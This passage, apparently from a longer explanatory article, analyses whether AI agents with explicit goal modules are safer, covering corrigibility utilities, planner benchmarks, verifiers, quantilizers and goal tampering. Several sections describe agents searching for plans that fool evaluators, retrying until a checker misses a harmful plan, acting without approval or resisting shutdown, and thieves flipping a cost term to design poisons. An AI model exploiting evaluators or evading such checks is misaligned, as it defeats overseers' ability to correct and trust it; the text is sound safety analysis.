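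Another approach ties the reward to what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns a reward for selling drinks to people who wear one. It gives everybody a wristband to sell more drinks. The fix is to reward a sale only if the customer would have received a wristband under a policy of always checking identification, because the robot can't influence what would have happened under that policy.

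Everitt and colleagues apply this idea to the reward function itself. Their agent pursues the goal that the user would have set if the agent had followed a safe default policy, such as going straight to the user and staying there. In the diamonds example, the agent predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and gathers them. Unlike an agent that ignores the change, it can plan for a correction. But it has to predict the user's choice accurately, and it may have reason to find out more by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the user.

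### Five separate utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) splits the agent's objective into five scores, called heads, and combines them *lexicographically*, so that higher heads always take priority. Each head has a weight large enough that gains on the lower heads can't make up for a violation. The weights below are an example that satisfies the paper's conditions.

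| Head | What it scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the expected working of the off switch | 8 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Caution | Minus the change in how well other goals could still be achieved | 5 |
| Task | Usefulness, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

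An agent that acts without approval instead of waiting loses 20 points on the deference head. It can gain at most 19 points elsewhere (12 on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task), so waiting always scores at least 1 point higher. Similarly, not lying scores at least 5 points higher than lying. Avoiding an irreversible action scores at least 0.5 points higher than taking it, if the action lowers the caution score by at least 0.5, or 2.5 points after weighting.

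Nayebi studies a one-round game in which a person can approve an agent's action or turn the agent off, and proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off switch working and tells the truth. The agent pursues its task only once it has met these conditions. People can replace the agent's task head once it is off, so accepting shutdown is a crude way of accepting a new goal.

If the heads are learned, and therefore slightly wrong, the chance of a violation is at most

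(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) ε

where the Δs are the three margins and ε is the planning error plus four times the modelling error. With the example weights, this is 3.2ε. The bound reaches 100% when the modelling error is 0.08, on a total score that runs from −30 to 17. The error must also stay below that limit in every possible situation, including the unusual ones, where learned scores are usually least reliable.

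The result for several rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires every margin to be larger than

2Mγ / (1−γ)

where γ is the discount and M is the sum of the weights (the last one multiplied by the largest possible task score). With the example weights, M is 30 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ has to be below 0.01. Other weights don't help much. The smallest margin can't exceed the caution weight, and Nayebi's conditions make M more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ is always below 0.1. A reward two steps away then counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. An agent this short-sighted would have little reason to protect its goal anyway. Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps between weights when γ is close to 1, but that also raises M.

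His guarantee that people benefit over several rounds has a similar problem. It requires the task score in every safe round to be at least the maximum possible score, and if the two are equal, the formula allows no error.

The truthfulness head also checks only whether each statement is true, not whether the agent leaves something out. Among true messages, the agent picks the one that most helps its task score. A robot whose task head doesn't account for the vase could get approval by accurately describing its route without mentioning the vase in the doorway.

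Nayebi also assumes that engineers build the five heads in permanently and that every agent the system creates inherits them. He proves that if somebody has modified an agent, no program can decide in every case whether it will ever violate these rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

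## What explicit goals cost in performance

Nayebi's agent waits for approval before it acts, which makes it slower but easier to control. A goal slot may also reduce performance, and the argument's fifth premise is that people will still find the resulting systems good enough to use.

### Measuring the cost

The cost is the loss in success, speed, data or range of tasks compared with the best system trained *end to end*, meaning that training adjusts one network to turn inputs directly into actions. For success on a given task,

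cost = S_end − S_slot

where S_end is the success rate of the best end-to-end system and S_slot that of the system with the goal slot. A negative cost means that the system with the goal slot does better.

A goal-conditioned policy, or a language model that reads its goal in a prompt, is trained end to end, so making the goal explicit loses almost no performance. Performance loss is a concern for formulas and cost modules, which also need a search and a model of the world.

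Published comparisons can badly misestimate how much performance an agent loses by using explicit goals. A planner with a depth camera and a library of recorded motions has an advantage over a policy with neither. Researchers often fine-tune the policy on a few dozen demonstrations, which gives little evidence of how it would perform with thousands. They also tend to test their own planner against other people's policies, and they are better at tuning their own planner.

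Reported success rates for the same method can differ widely between testers. Zhou and colleagues reported that DINO-WM succeeded in 98% of attempts in a maze and 90% when pushing a block. In *LaLa-World*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) retrained it with the public code and measured 59.4% and 65.6%. They used the same planning settings for every method, which may not have suited DINO-WM, so their lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate.

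### Planning among ready-made motions

*Grounded World Model* reports one of the largest advantages for a planner over end-to-end policies. Its cost module uses a network pretrained to find videos that match a text. The world model predicts how this network would encode a video of the robot carrying out a candidate motion, and the cost is lower when that encoding is closer to the encoding of the instruction. A person can change the goal by typing a new instruction, because the world model does not take the instruction as input.

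The tasks took place on a simulated table with four coloured cubes and three printed pictures. One instruction was to put the purple cube on the result of 4 times 7. Ten vision-language-action models were fine-tuned on 1,728 recorded demonstrations of 288 training tasks. The world model learned from the same recordings without the instructions. A separate set of 288 test tasks had new pictures, colours and descriptions but required the same 12 motions.

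| System | Success on training tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, instruction split into picking and placing | 92% | 87% |
| Planner, whole instruction | 82% | 73% |
| Planner, split instruction, actions given to the world model as numbers | 74% | 24% |
| InstructVLA, the best of the ten policies | 89% | 47% |
| π0.5 | 99% | 26% |
| Average of the ten policies | 90% | 22% |

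The planner only had to choose among the 12 recorded motions, while the policies had to generate their own. The policies still moved well in the new scenes, but they picked up the wrong cube or put it on the wrong picture. The test therefore measures whether a system interprets the instruction correctly, and provides little evidence about whether a planner could find a new motion.

Cost is defined relative to the best end-to-end system, so the planner's 87% should be compared with InstructVLA's 47%, not the average of 22%. Part of this 40-point gap comes from splitting the instruction, which raised the planner's score but lowered InstructVLA's to 30%. When both receive whole instructions, the gap is 26 points.

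Having a cost module doesn't explain the gain either. The version in the third row has the same cost module, but its world model receives each action as a list of numbers instead of as pictures of the arm's future positions, and it generalizes about as badly as the policies. Success also depended on the quality of the pretrained network. When the researchers scored real future videos, so that prediction errors played no part, success was 93% with a network of 8 billion weights and 33% with the 2-billion-weight version. The planner's success seems to come largely from general knowledge in a pretrained network that the planner's training left unchanged. Fine-tuning may have damaged similar knowledge in the policies. Before fine-tuning, the language model inside InstructVLA identified the right picture in 81% of the test scenes, while the finished policy reached it in 51%, although moving a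 cube to a picture is also harder than pointing at it.

In a more realistic simulator, the planner completed 70 of 70 trials. π0.5 completed 37 when every pick in which the object rose by 1 cm at any point was counted, and 7 under the rule applied to the other systems. In most of its failed picks, π0.5 reached the object correctly and then dropped it. The planner had a depth camera, a network that proposes grasps and a program that computes collision-free paths. TiPToP, which has the same aids and uses a language model to write a symbolic goal, completed 66 trials. Much of π0.5's deficit is therefore in grasping. The researchers don't expect the margins to carry over to other scenes, since they tested only one and chose its camera view after trying two views.

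The planner did less well when it had to find its own motion. In a pushing test, the cross-entropy method searched over endpoints on the table, and the robot moved the named cube by at least 3 cm in 153 of 300 trials. It never moved a wrong cube, so the cost module identified the right object every time but didn't guide the arm precisely enough in the other trials.

### Adding a planner to a policy

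A planner can also use a policy as its starting point. *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) gave an instruction to a video model, which generated a short video of the task being done, and used six frames from it as subgoals. At each step, the policy π0 proposed a movement, and the cross-entropy method adjusted it to bring the world model's prediction closer to the current subgoal. A person could easily inspect the six subgoals before the robot moves, although a learned model chose them.

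Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both the video model and π0 on the same 40 demonstrations, ten for each of four pick-and-place tasks on a physical arm. They also tested the system on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated two-stage tasks.

| Version | Physical arm, 80 trials | LIBERO-10, 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Planner aiming at a picture of the finished task | 0% | 0% |
| π0 alone | 13.8% | 38% |
| Planner with generated subgoals, without π0 | 55.0% | 22% |
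| Full system | 68.8% | 60% |
| Full system with subgoals from an expert's recording | Not tested | 88% |

On the arm, most of the gain came from the subgoals. As with V-JEPA 2-AC, the intermediate pictures led the planner to fetch the object first. On LIBERO-10, neither the subgoals nor the policy did well without the other. In the last row, only the subgoal pictures changed and success rose by 28 points, which measures how much a flawed goal lowers performance.

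The planner had more data than π0 because its world model also learned from about five hours of play, in which people moved the arm around without a particular task. A policy that learns by imitation can't easily use such recordings. Being able to use them is an advantage of planners, but the extra data makes the comparison with π0 less direct.

Ten demonstrations per task is also very little for a policy, and on LIBERO-10 π0 had only five. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports that π0 scores 85.2% on the same ten tasks (called "Long" in the earlier LIBERO results) when trained on the benchmark's standard dataset, which has about 42 demonstrations per task. The full system scores 22 points higher than π0 trained on five demonstrations per task, but 25 points lower than π0 trained on the standard dataset. The two π0 scores come from different test runs, and the planner would presumably improve with more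 data too. Still, whether explicit goals help or hurt performance can depend on how much data the policy gets.

### The price in time

Planning takes longer than running a policy, sometimes many times longer. On a simulated pushing task, the system of Liu and colleagues needed about 8 seconds per planning call to exceed 60% success, while the policy produced a movement in less than 0.2 seconds. Without movements proposed by the policy, planning reached only 33% success at 50 seconds per call. Planning is much faster with few candidates. The planner in *Grounded World Model* scored 16 proposed motions in about 2.5 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

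In *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) measured how much a delay helps a small robot arm sort and stack blocks. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, proposes three plans. A world model predicts the outcome of each, and a learned critic estimates the probability that the predicted final scene satisfies the written goal. If no plan passes, GPT-4o proposes new ones.

| | GPT-4o's first plan | With verification |
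|---|---|---|
| Time per planning call | 3.4 s | 24.0 s |
| Time per episode | 81 s | 109 s |
| Correct plans | 93.3% | 100% |
| Successful episodes | 53.3% | 83.3% |

GPT-4o's plans were wrong in 6.7% of the 60 episodes, so better plans can account for at most 6.7 of the 30 percentage points of improvement. The rest arose while the arm grasped and placed blocks, for which both versions used the same routines. With ten episodes per task, some of that remaining difference may be luck.

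Verification helped GPT-4o much more on a task it did poorly alone than on one it already did well. On CALVIN, a simulated test that requires five tasks in a row, verification raised success from 70% to 75%, which Eze and Crick call supporting rather than conclusive evidence. On a cluttered assembly task, it raised success from 17% to 58%. A different verifier, which generated pictures of the outcomes, reached 55%, so the gain doesn't depend on this particular world model.

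Planning adds even less to a trained policy that rarely fails. *World-Value-Action Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that imagines several future videos, scores them with a value module and shifts toward the better ones over a few rounds. Without this planning, its average success on LIBERO fell from 98.1% to 96.4%, and on the long tasks from 94.4% to 91.8%. Planning therefore cut the average failure rate by about half, from 3.6% to 1.9%. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, while the computing time kept growing. Like a reward head, the value module would need retraining for a new goal.

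A policy can predict future states without scoring anything. PLaW-VLA adds to π0.5 a network that predicts future states and passes them to the part that generates movements. This takes about 70 milliseconds. Average success on LIBERO hardly changed (97.4% against π0.5's 96.9%), but on the longest group of RoboTwin tasks, in randomized scenes, it rose from 67.4% to 79.2%. Hiding the predictions during the test lowered the policy's LIBERO score to 93.05%, which shows that it relies on them.

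When a planner beats a policy that acts without looking ahead, the gain may come from prediction rather than from the planner's explicit goal. If so, developers who care only about success have less reason to build a separate objective that people could edit, because an end-to-end policy without one can also predict.

### Games and formal planning

Search toward a written objective has succeeded most clearly in board games. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and by 2018 it had beaten the strongest programs in all three. The rules were a perfect world model, and the result of each game was an exact score. In 2019, MuZero showed that a program could learn the world model too.

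These victories are weaker evidence about editable goals. If somebody changed AlphaZero's objective to forcing a draw, its critic would still favour positions that lead to a win, much as an outdated critic sends the robot to its old goal. Changing the goal would in practice require another round of training.

Classical planners remain fully editable, and for decades no system trained end to end could compete with them on the planning problems they were built for. Several well-known studies had found that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition. The tasks were newly written, so the models could not have seen the answers in training, and a validation program checked every plan.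 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the strongest classical planner solved 234. OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners.

The researchers then replaced all the meaningful names in the task descriptions. In the two-room problem, the action `move` might become `x17`. Classical planners search the same way whatever the names are. The language models did worse, so part of their ability depends on what the words mean, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did about as well as the strongest classical planners.

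On these tasks, a classical planner therefore solves 11 fewer of the 360 tasks than a language model, a difference of 3 percentage points. A language model can also do the search without giving up the goal formula, because a validation program checks a plan against the formula in the same way whoever wrote it. An accepted plan then has the same guarantee as one from a classical planner. However, an exhaustive search can also prove that no plan exists, which a language model's failed attempt cannot do.

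This comparison also uses the kind of tasks that classical planners handle best, because each one comes with a complete description of the actions and the initial facts.

### Why general systems are trained end to end

The strongest general-purpose systems of 2026 are language models trained end to end. They receive their goal as text, and no separate module scores predicted outcomes against it.

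One reason is that nobody can write most objectives as a function. For the robot in two rooms, a line of arithmetic scores any predicted cell. For "write a fair summary of this contract", someone would need a function that scores every possible summary, including bad ones that resemble good ones. Byrnes objects to LeCun's intrinsic cost because nobody knows what code to write for it, and that objection applies to everyday office work as much as to kindness.

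End-to-end training gets around this problem without solving it. Developers can train on exact scores where they have them, such as whether a program passes its tests, and on learned estimates of people's preferences elsewhere. The finished model then generalizes from its training examples to requests that nobody could score.

There are also no world models for most of this work. To plan a negotiation by search, an agent would have to predict how the other side responds to each possible letter. The learned world models in robotics mostly predict a few seconds of movement. Song and colleagues made them more general by describing actions in words, so that one model can learn from seven simulated and physical settings. It averaged 72.1% on five simulated tasks, compared with 64.6% for the best existing method, which trains a separate model for each setting. In simulated kitchens absent from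 its training data, it placed objects correctly in 46.9% of attempts. This is progress, but these tasks still come with a picture of the goal and a short list of possible movements.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known general case against built-in structure in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods overtake these programs as computers get faster. The planning results of Corrêa and colleagues fit this pattern. Researchers have refined planning programs since the 1970s, and a model trained on general material now solves slightly more of the tasks.

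However, search is one of the two general methods that Sutton says keep improving with more computation. His argument counts against hand-written action rules and cost functions, which encode what people know about a subject. It counts less clearly against a goal slot, which records what somebody wants and need not contain any knowledge of how to get it. A separate slot does restrict training, since engineers who keep the goal out of the world model give up any accuracy it would have added. That loss may be small when predictions don't depend on the goal.

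Planners have also benefited from general learning. The planner in *Grounded World Model* works because of a large pretrained network, and the system of Liu and colleagues does better with a better policy or better subgoals. If this continues, the gap between planners and end-to-end systems may depend more on which has the larger pretrained model than on whether the goal has its own module. Nobody has yet tested this at the scale of the leading language models, so the argument from general learning is a reason to expect explicit goals to reduce performance in general systems, but not a measurement of that loss.

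### Where the cost is low and where it is too high

Explicit goals improve performance when people can state the objective exactly and have a reliable model of what actions do, as in Go. They also appear to help robots that must follow unfamiliar instructions after training on few demonstrations, at least when the robots have a supply of good candidate motions. This advantage for robots could disappear as policies train on more data, and all the supporting results come from the planner's developers.

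When a problem has a complete formal description, explicit goals raise or lower performance by a few points, and checking a language model's plan against the formula removes most of any loss. In slow work such as sorting blocks, the extra half minute per episode hardly matters.

Planning is impractical when a robot has too little time to act. A robot has less than a second to catch a falling vase, and V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to plan each action. Planning is also impractical for most of the open-ended work that people now give to language models, because the planner has no function to score outcomes and no model to predict them. Text is the only one of the four goal slots that suits such work.

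## Whether an explicit objective makes an agent safer or more dangerous

The sixth premise of the argument for goal slots is that an agent that satisfies the other five is safer than one whose objective is spread across its weights.

The same five properties can make a badly chosen goal more harmful. An obedient agent will carry out the bad goal. An agent with no other objective has no trained caution to hold it back, and an agent that accepts every edit will accept a thief's edits too. An agent that performs well will find ways to reach the goal that a weaker one would miss. So the sixth premise depends largely on whether people can catch bad goals in time.

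### Checking a goal before the agent acts

People can check a written goal by reading it, which they can't do with learned weights. Someone who reads that the robot's cost function counts only the distance to (7,3) can ask about the vase before the robot moves. Mini and colleagues, by contrast, needed about 5,000 mazes to work out what their network pursued, and their account was still incomplete.

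Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose turning such checks into proofs. Their design has a world model that describes the effects of the AI's actions and a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

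In the two-room example, suppose a person is standing at (7,1) and the specification forbids the robot to enter any cell where the person might be. In the world model, the person may stay put or move one cell per step. The model gives no probabilities for these moves, so the plan has to be safe whatever the person does. The robot's eight-move route enters the doorway on the fourth move, when the person could also be there, so the verifier rejects the plan even though a collision is unlikely. If the verifier instead approves one move at a time, checking where the person is before each move, the robot can go through the doorway as long as the person stays away from it.

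The proof is only as good as the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is proven safe for *n* steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 99.2% for eight moves and 37% for a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

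They also grade each part of such a system by how much safety it would provide. A trained black-box simulator, which most learned planners in robotics use, is at level 1 of 5 for world models. A limit written in a system prompt would be at level 2 of 7 for specifications, because a black-box model interprets it. Ordinary testing is at level 1 or 2 of 10 for verifiers, and strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. In one of their examples, a household robot's specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but they don't write this as a formula, and they acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with disputed edge cases. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents automatically verifiable learned world models as a vision for the next generation of agents, though it cites early work on measuring how far a learned model departs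 from a symbolic one.

This approach doesn't require the agent to store its goal in a separate module. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee holds however the AI was built, even if nobody can interpret it, because the verifier checks the system or its output against an external specification. An end-to-end policy could pass the same check. A planner has a practical advantage because the verifier can check its whole plan before it acts. But the argument mainly supports writing down what the agent must not do, and only indirectly supports a separate goal module.

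### The same wrong goal with and without search

The harm a slightly wrong goal does depends on how the agent uses the goal. Suppose a robot has to put away ten dishes, and the designer's score counts the dishes a camera can no longer see. The score is slightly wrong because it ignores where the dishes went. The robot has a world model that correctly predicts the result of any plan, and 1,000 recordings of people doing the job.

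| What the person did | Recordings | Score | Dishes put away minus dishes thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 4 dishes away | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| Put 6 dishes away | 400 | 6 | 6 |
| Put 8 dishes away | 99 | 8 | 8 |
| Tipped all ten into the rubbish | 1 | 10 | −10 |

An imitating policy takes the goal and the world model's predictions as inputs and reproduces what people did in the recordings. It puts away 5.2 dishes on average and uses the rubbish bin once in a thousand attempts. A planner with the same goal and world model searches for the highest-scoring plan and tips the dishes into the rubbish bin every time.

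Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls the planner a *direct* optimizer and the policy an *amortized* one. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer in each new situation. An amortized optimizer learns a function from situations to answers, so the heavy computation happens during training. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the optimal solution, while an amortized one learns the exact distribution of answers its data support.

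More computing power therefore affects the safety of direct and amortized optimizers differently. A direct optimizer's behaviour can depart from its past behaviour without limit, and Millidge thinks that only its reward function can keep it safe. If harmful actions are improbable in an amortized optimizer's training data, they remain improbable as it models those data more accurately. The main risk is then that it generalizes wrongly to unfamiliar situations. Engineers can also influence its behaviour by choosing its training data.

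The distinction depends on whether a system searches, which is separate from whether it has a goal slot. A goal-conditioned policy, for example, has a slot but mostly doesn't search. Many systems combine search with amortization, as AlphaGo did by using a trained network to guide its search. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mixture of this kind, mostly amortized, but is uncertain. An amortized system may also learn to search, either inside the network or across several steps if it can write notes to itself. Language models that reason at length before acting have many steps in which to do this, so their initial training by imitation is only weak evidence that they don't search.

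### Turner's argument against evaluators

Turner, who denies that reward is a trained agent's goal, made a separate argument later in 2022 against agents that look for plans an evaluator will score highly. He argues that such an agent has a reason to find plans that fool the evaluator. An agent that aims to maximize an evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce values diamonds only when they raise the estimate.

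In his analogy, a mother wants her child to work hard at school. One version of the child cares about working hard, and the other cares about doing what she would rate as working hard. The two behave alike at first. Then the second child discovers that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher if they involve time near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, he finds more of these errors in her ratings.

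The argument applies to any planner that searches every possible plan for the best score, because the optimizer's curse grows with the number of plans. The agent doesn't have to tamper with the evaluator, which may be just a function inside its own planner. Turner estimates a roughly 95% chance that people will fail to train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and roughly 90% even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter. These are personal judgements, but Tian and colleagues did observe the effect in small planners, finding plans that succeeded only in the model's predictions.

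Turner accepts an exception when the score only marks a few plans that people wrote themselves, because the agent then has nothing to exploit. The formula for the robot in two rooms is similarly safe within its model, because it is exact and there are only nineteen cells. Problems arise when people want the agent to find a plan they could not have specified, which is the usual reason for building a planner.

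His alternative is an agent that cares directly about diamonds or hard work. It would consider a few plans suggested by its learned habits, and would try to avoid being fooled, since a plan that merely looked good would not produce what it cares about. But its values would be in its weights, so people could no longer read and edit them in a designated place.

### Whether moving the goal into the weights helps

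Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, calls Turner's argument important but rejects the conclusion that people should avoid evaluators. He thinks the danger comes from selecting plans strongly for something slightly different from what people want, wherever that goal is stored. Training can instil the wrong values as easily as a designer can write the wrong score. For example, if an agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of a camera and the trainer rewards it by mistake, the agent may learn to value pictures of diamonds.

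Shah argues that considering only a few plans doesn't guarantee safety either, because it matters how the plans were generated. If the robot draws three plans at random from the recordings and carries out the one with the highest score, it throws the dishes away 0.3% of the time. If a network trained on the faulty score proposes the three plans, all of them may involve throwing the dishes away.

Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. A person with an odd habit in one rare situation can still live well, but a single badly overrated plan ruins the result of an exhaustive search. He adds that an agent that cares about diamonds may stumble on a plan that fools it, while an agent that pursues high scores looks for such plans.

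Shah doubts that this difference is as large as it seems. Suppose an agent that values diamonds runs many factories and finds a cheaper process that leaves impurities. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency then favors borderline cases of its own concept, much as a planner's search favors plans that exploit flaws in its evaluator.

Byrnes similarly argues that if a programmer wants diamonds and the agent has learned a slightly different idea of a diamond, the agent will think it has found a clever way to make many diamonds, while the programmer will think it has found a loophole. The conflict seems to disappear only if one ignores the programmer. Turner later said that much of his apparent disagreement with Byrnes came from his own unclear writing.

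These replies weaken the case for moving the goal into the weights, because the move leaves any error in the goal in place and makes it harder to find, but they don't show that exhaustive search is safe. If the dish robot's goal is in a slot, a person can notice that the score ignores where the dishes go, but has to do so before the planner exploits the omission. Both sides could accept a design that keeps the goal readable and limits how hard the agent searches.

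### Limiting the search

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a design, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution γ, such as how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and draws an action at random from that part.

The design limits the harm that a wrong score can do. Keeping a fraction *q* makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, including costs that the designer didn't think of, this gives

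E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) E_γ[c]

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average as choosing from the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. The table compares ways of choosing a plan for the ten dishes. The last column is the average number of dishes put away minus the number thrown away.

| How the robot chooses | Chance that it throws the dishes away | Average result |
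|---|---|---|
| Copies the recordings | 0.1% | 5.2 |
| Best score of 3 plans drawn from the recordings | 0.3% | 6.2 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 1% | 7.8 |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 10% | 6.2 |
| Best score of 300 plans drawn from the recordings | 26% | 3.3 |
| Best score of all plans | 100% | −10 |

Moderate selection does better than copying, but more selection does worse. The best amount depends on how common the bad plan is in the recordings, and a designer who knew about that plan could correct the score instead.

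A quantilizer limits usefulness as well as harm. Choosing from the top 10% of what people do can't produce a plan that people would almost never think of, so a quantilizer is a poor way to get results far beyond human ability. It also needs a safe base distribution. If one recording in a million shows a disaster, choosing from the top 10% could raise the rate to one in 100,000, which may be too high.

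The risk also grows with repetition. Over 100 evenings, the robot that picks from the top 10% has a 63% chance of throwing the dishes away at least once, compared with about 10% for the robot that copies the recordings. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

Giving the goal an upper limit also reduces the pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, so it gains nothing by pushing further. The dish robot's goal might be to get at least eight dishes out of sight. The robot then has no reason to prefer the rubbish bin, but putting the dishes there still meets the goal, and the goal doesn't determine which successful plan the robot picks. An agent could also decide that the surest way to meet a modest target is to build another agent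 that maximizes the score. A quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely do.

### Predictors that pursue no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would remove the goal from the most capable part of the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, on which he is first author, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions instead of acting in the world. A world model generates theories, and another component uses them to produce answers and estimate their uncertainty.

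The uncertainty estimate matters because learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version, a neural network approximates P(T|D), the probability of each theory *T* given the data *D*. In the dish example, suppose the data imply a 90% probability that the bin is for storage and a 10% probability that a truck takes its contents away. A system that uses only the most probable theory predicts no lost dishes, while one that averages over both predicts an expected loss of one dish out of ten and would reject the plan if the limit were half a dish. Computing the exact probabilities is usually infeasible, but more training should make the approximation more accurate.

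Such a predictor could check the plans of a separate agent, but how reliable the check is depends on how the agent uses the predictor. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if it has an incentive to, for instance because the helper supplies its training signal, and less likely to if its optimization is largely independent of the helper's output.

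If the agent can try again after each rejection, its choice of plan depends on the checker. Suppose the checker catches 99% of harmful plans, its errors are independent, and the agent keeps proposing harmful ones. The chance that at least one gets through is 1% after one proposal and about 63% after 100. Engineers can limit the number of attempts or have the agent stop and ask a person.

A predictor without goals can also become part of an agent. If somebody has it rate thousands of plans and carries out the one rated highest, the system is a planner again, and the search favors plans that the predictor overrates. The proposal therefore protects people mainly if they don't connect the predictor to an automatic search, and they would be tempted to connect it because the resulting agent would be more useful.

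### Changes of goal by the wrong person

If an agent's goal is easy to change, anyone who can change it can use the agent for their own purposes. When a planner's world model has no information about the goal, a thief who edits the cost module can apply all of the planner's abilities to a new goal. For example, if a planner designs medicines and its cost module penalizes toxic molecules, reversing the sign of that term makes the planner search for poisons. This requires no retraining, and the planner does not resist the change.

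A policy trained end to end is harder to redirect in this way, because it is only good at pursuing the kinds of goals its training covered, and it may have learned to refuse some of them. GPT-5 mini tends to protect private records even when its instructions conflict with doing so. This makes it less obedient, but it would also obstruct someone who wanted to steal the records. Removing this tendency through training would make the model easier to correct but also to misuse.

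Restricting who can edit the goal helps against outsiders, but not when the system's owner has the harmful goal. Access is easier to restrict when the goal is in a cost module, which only an engineer with the right permissions needs to touch, than when it is text in the same context as web pages and messages. Several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested let a user's message override the developer's goal.

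Limits outside the agent can work in that case too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and of AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, or that have a remote off switch. Putting a new goal in the slot does not change what such a machine can do. These devices need much simpler specifications than "cause no harm". Their proofs cover only the behaviour that the designers modelled, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.
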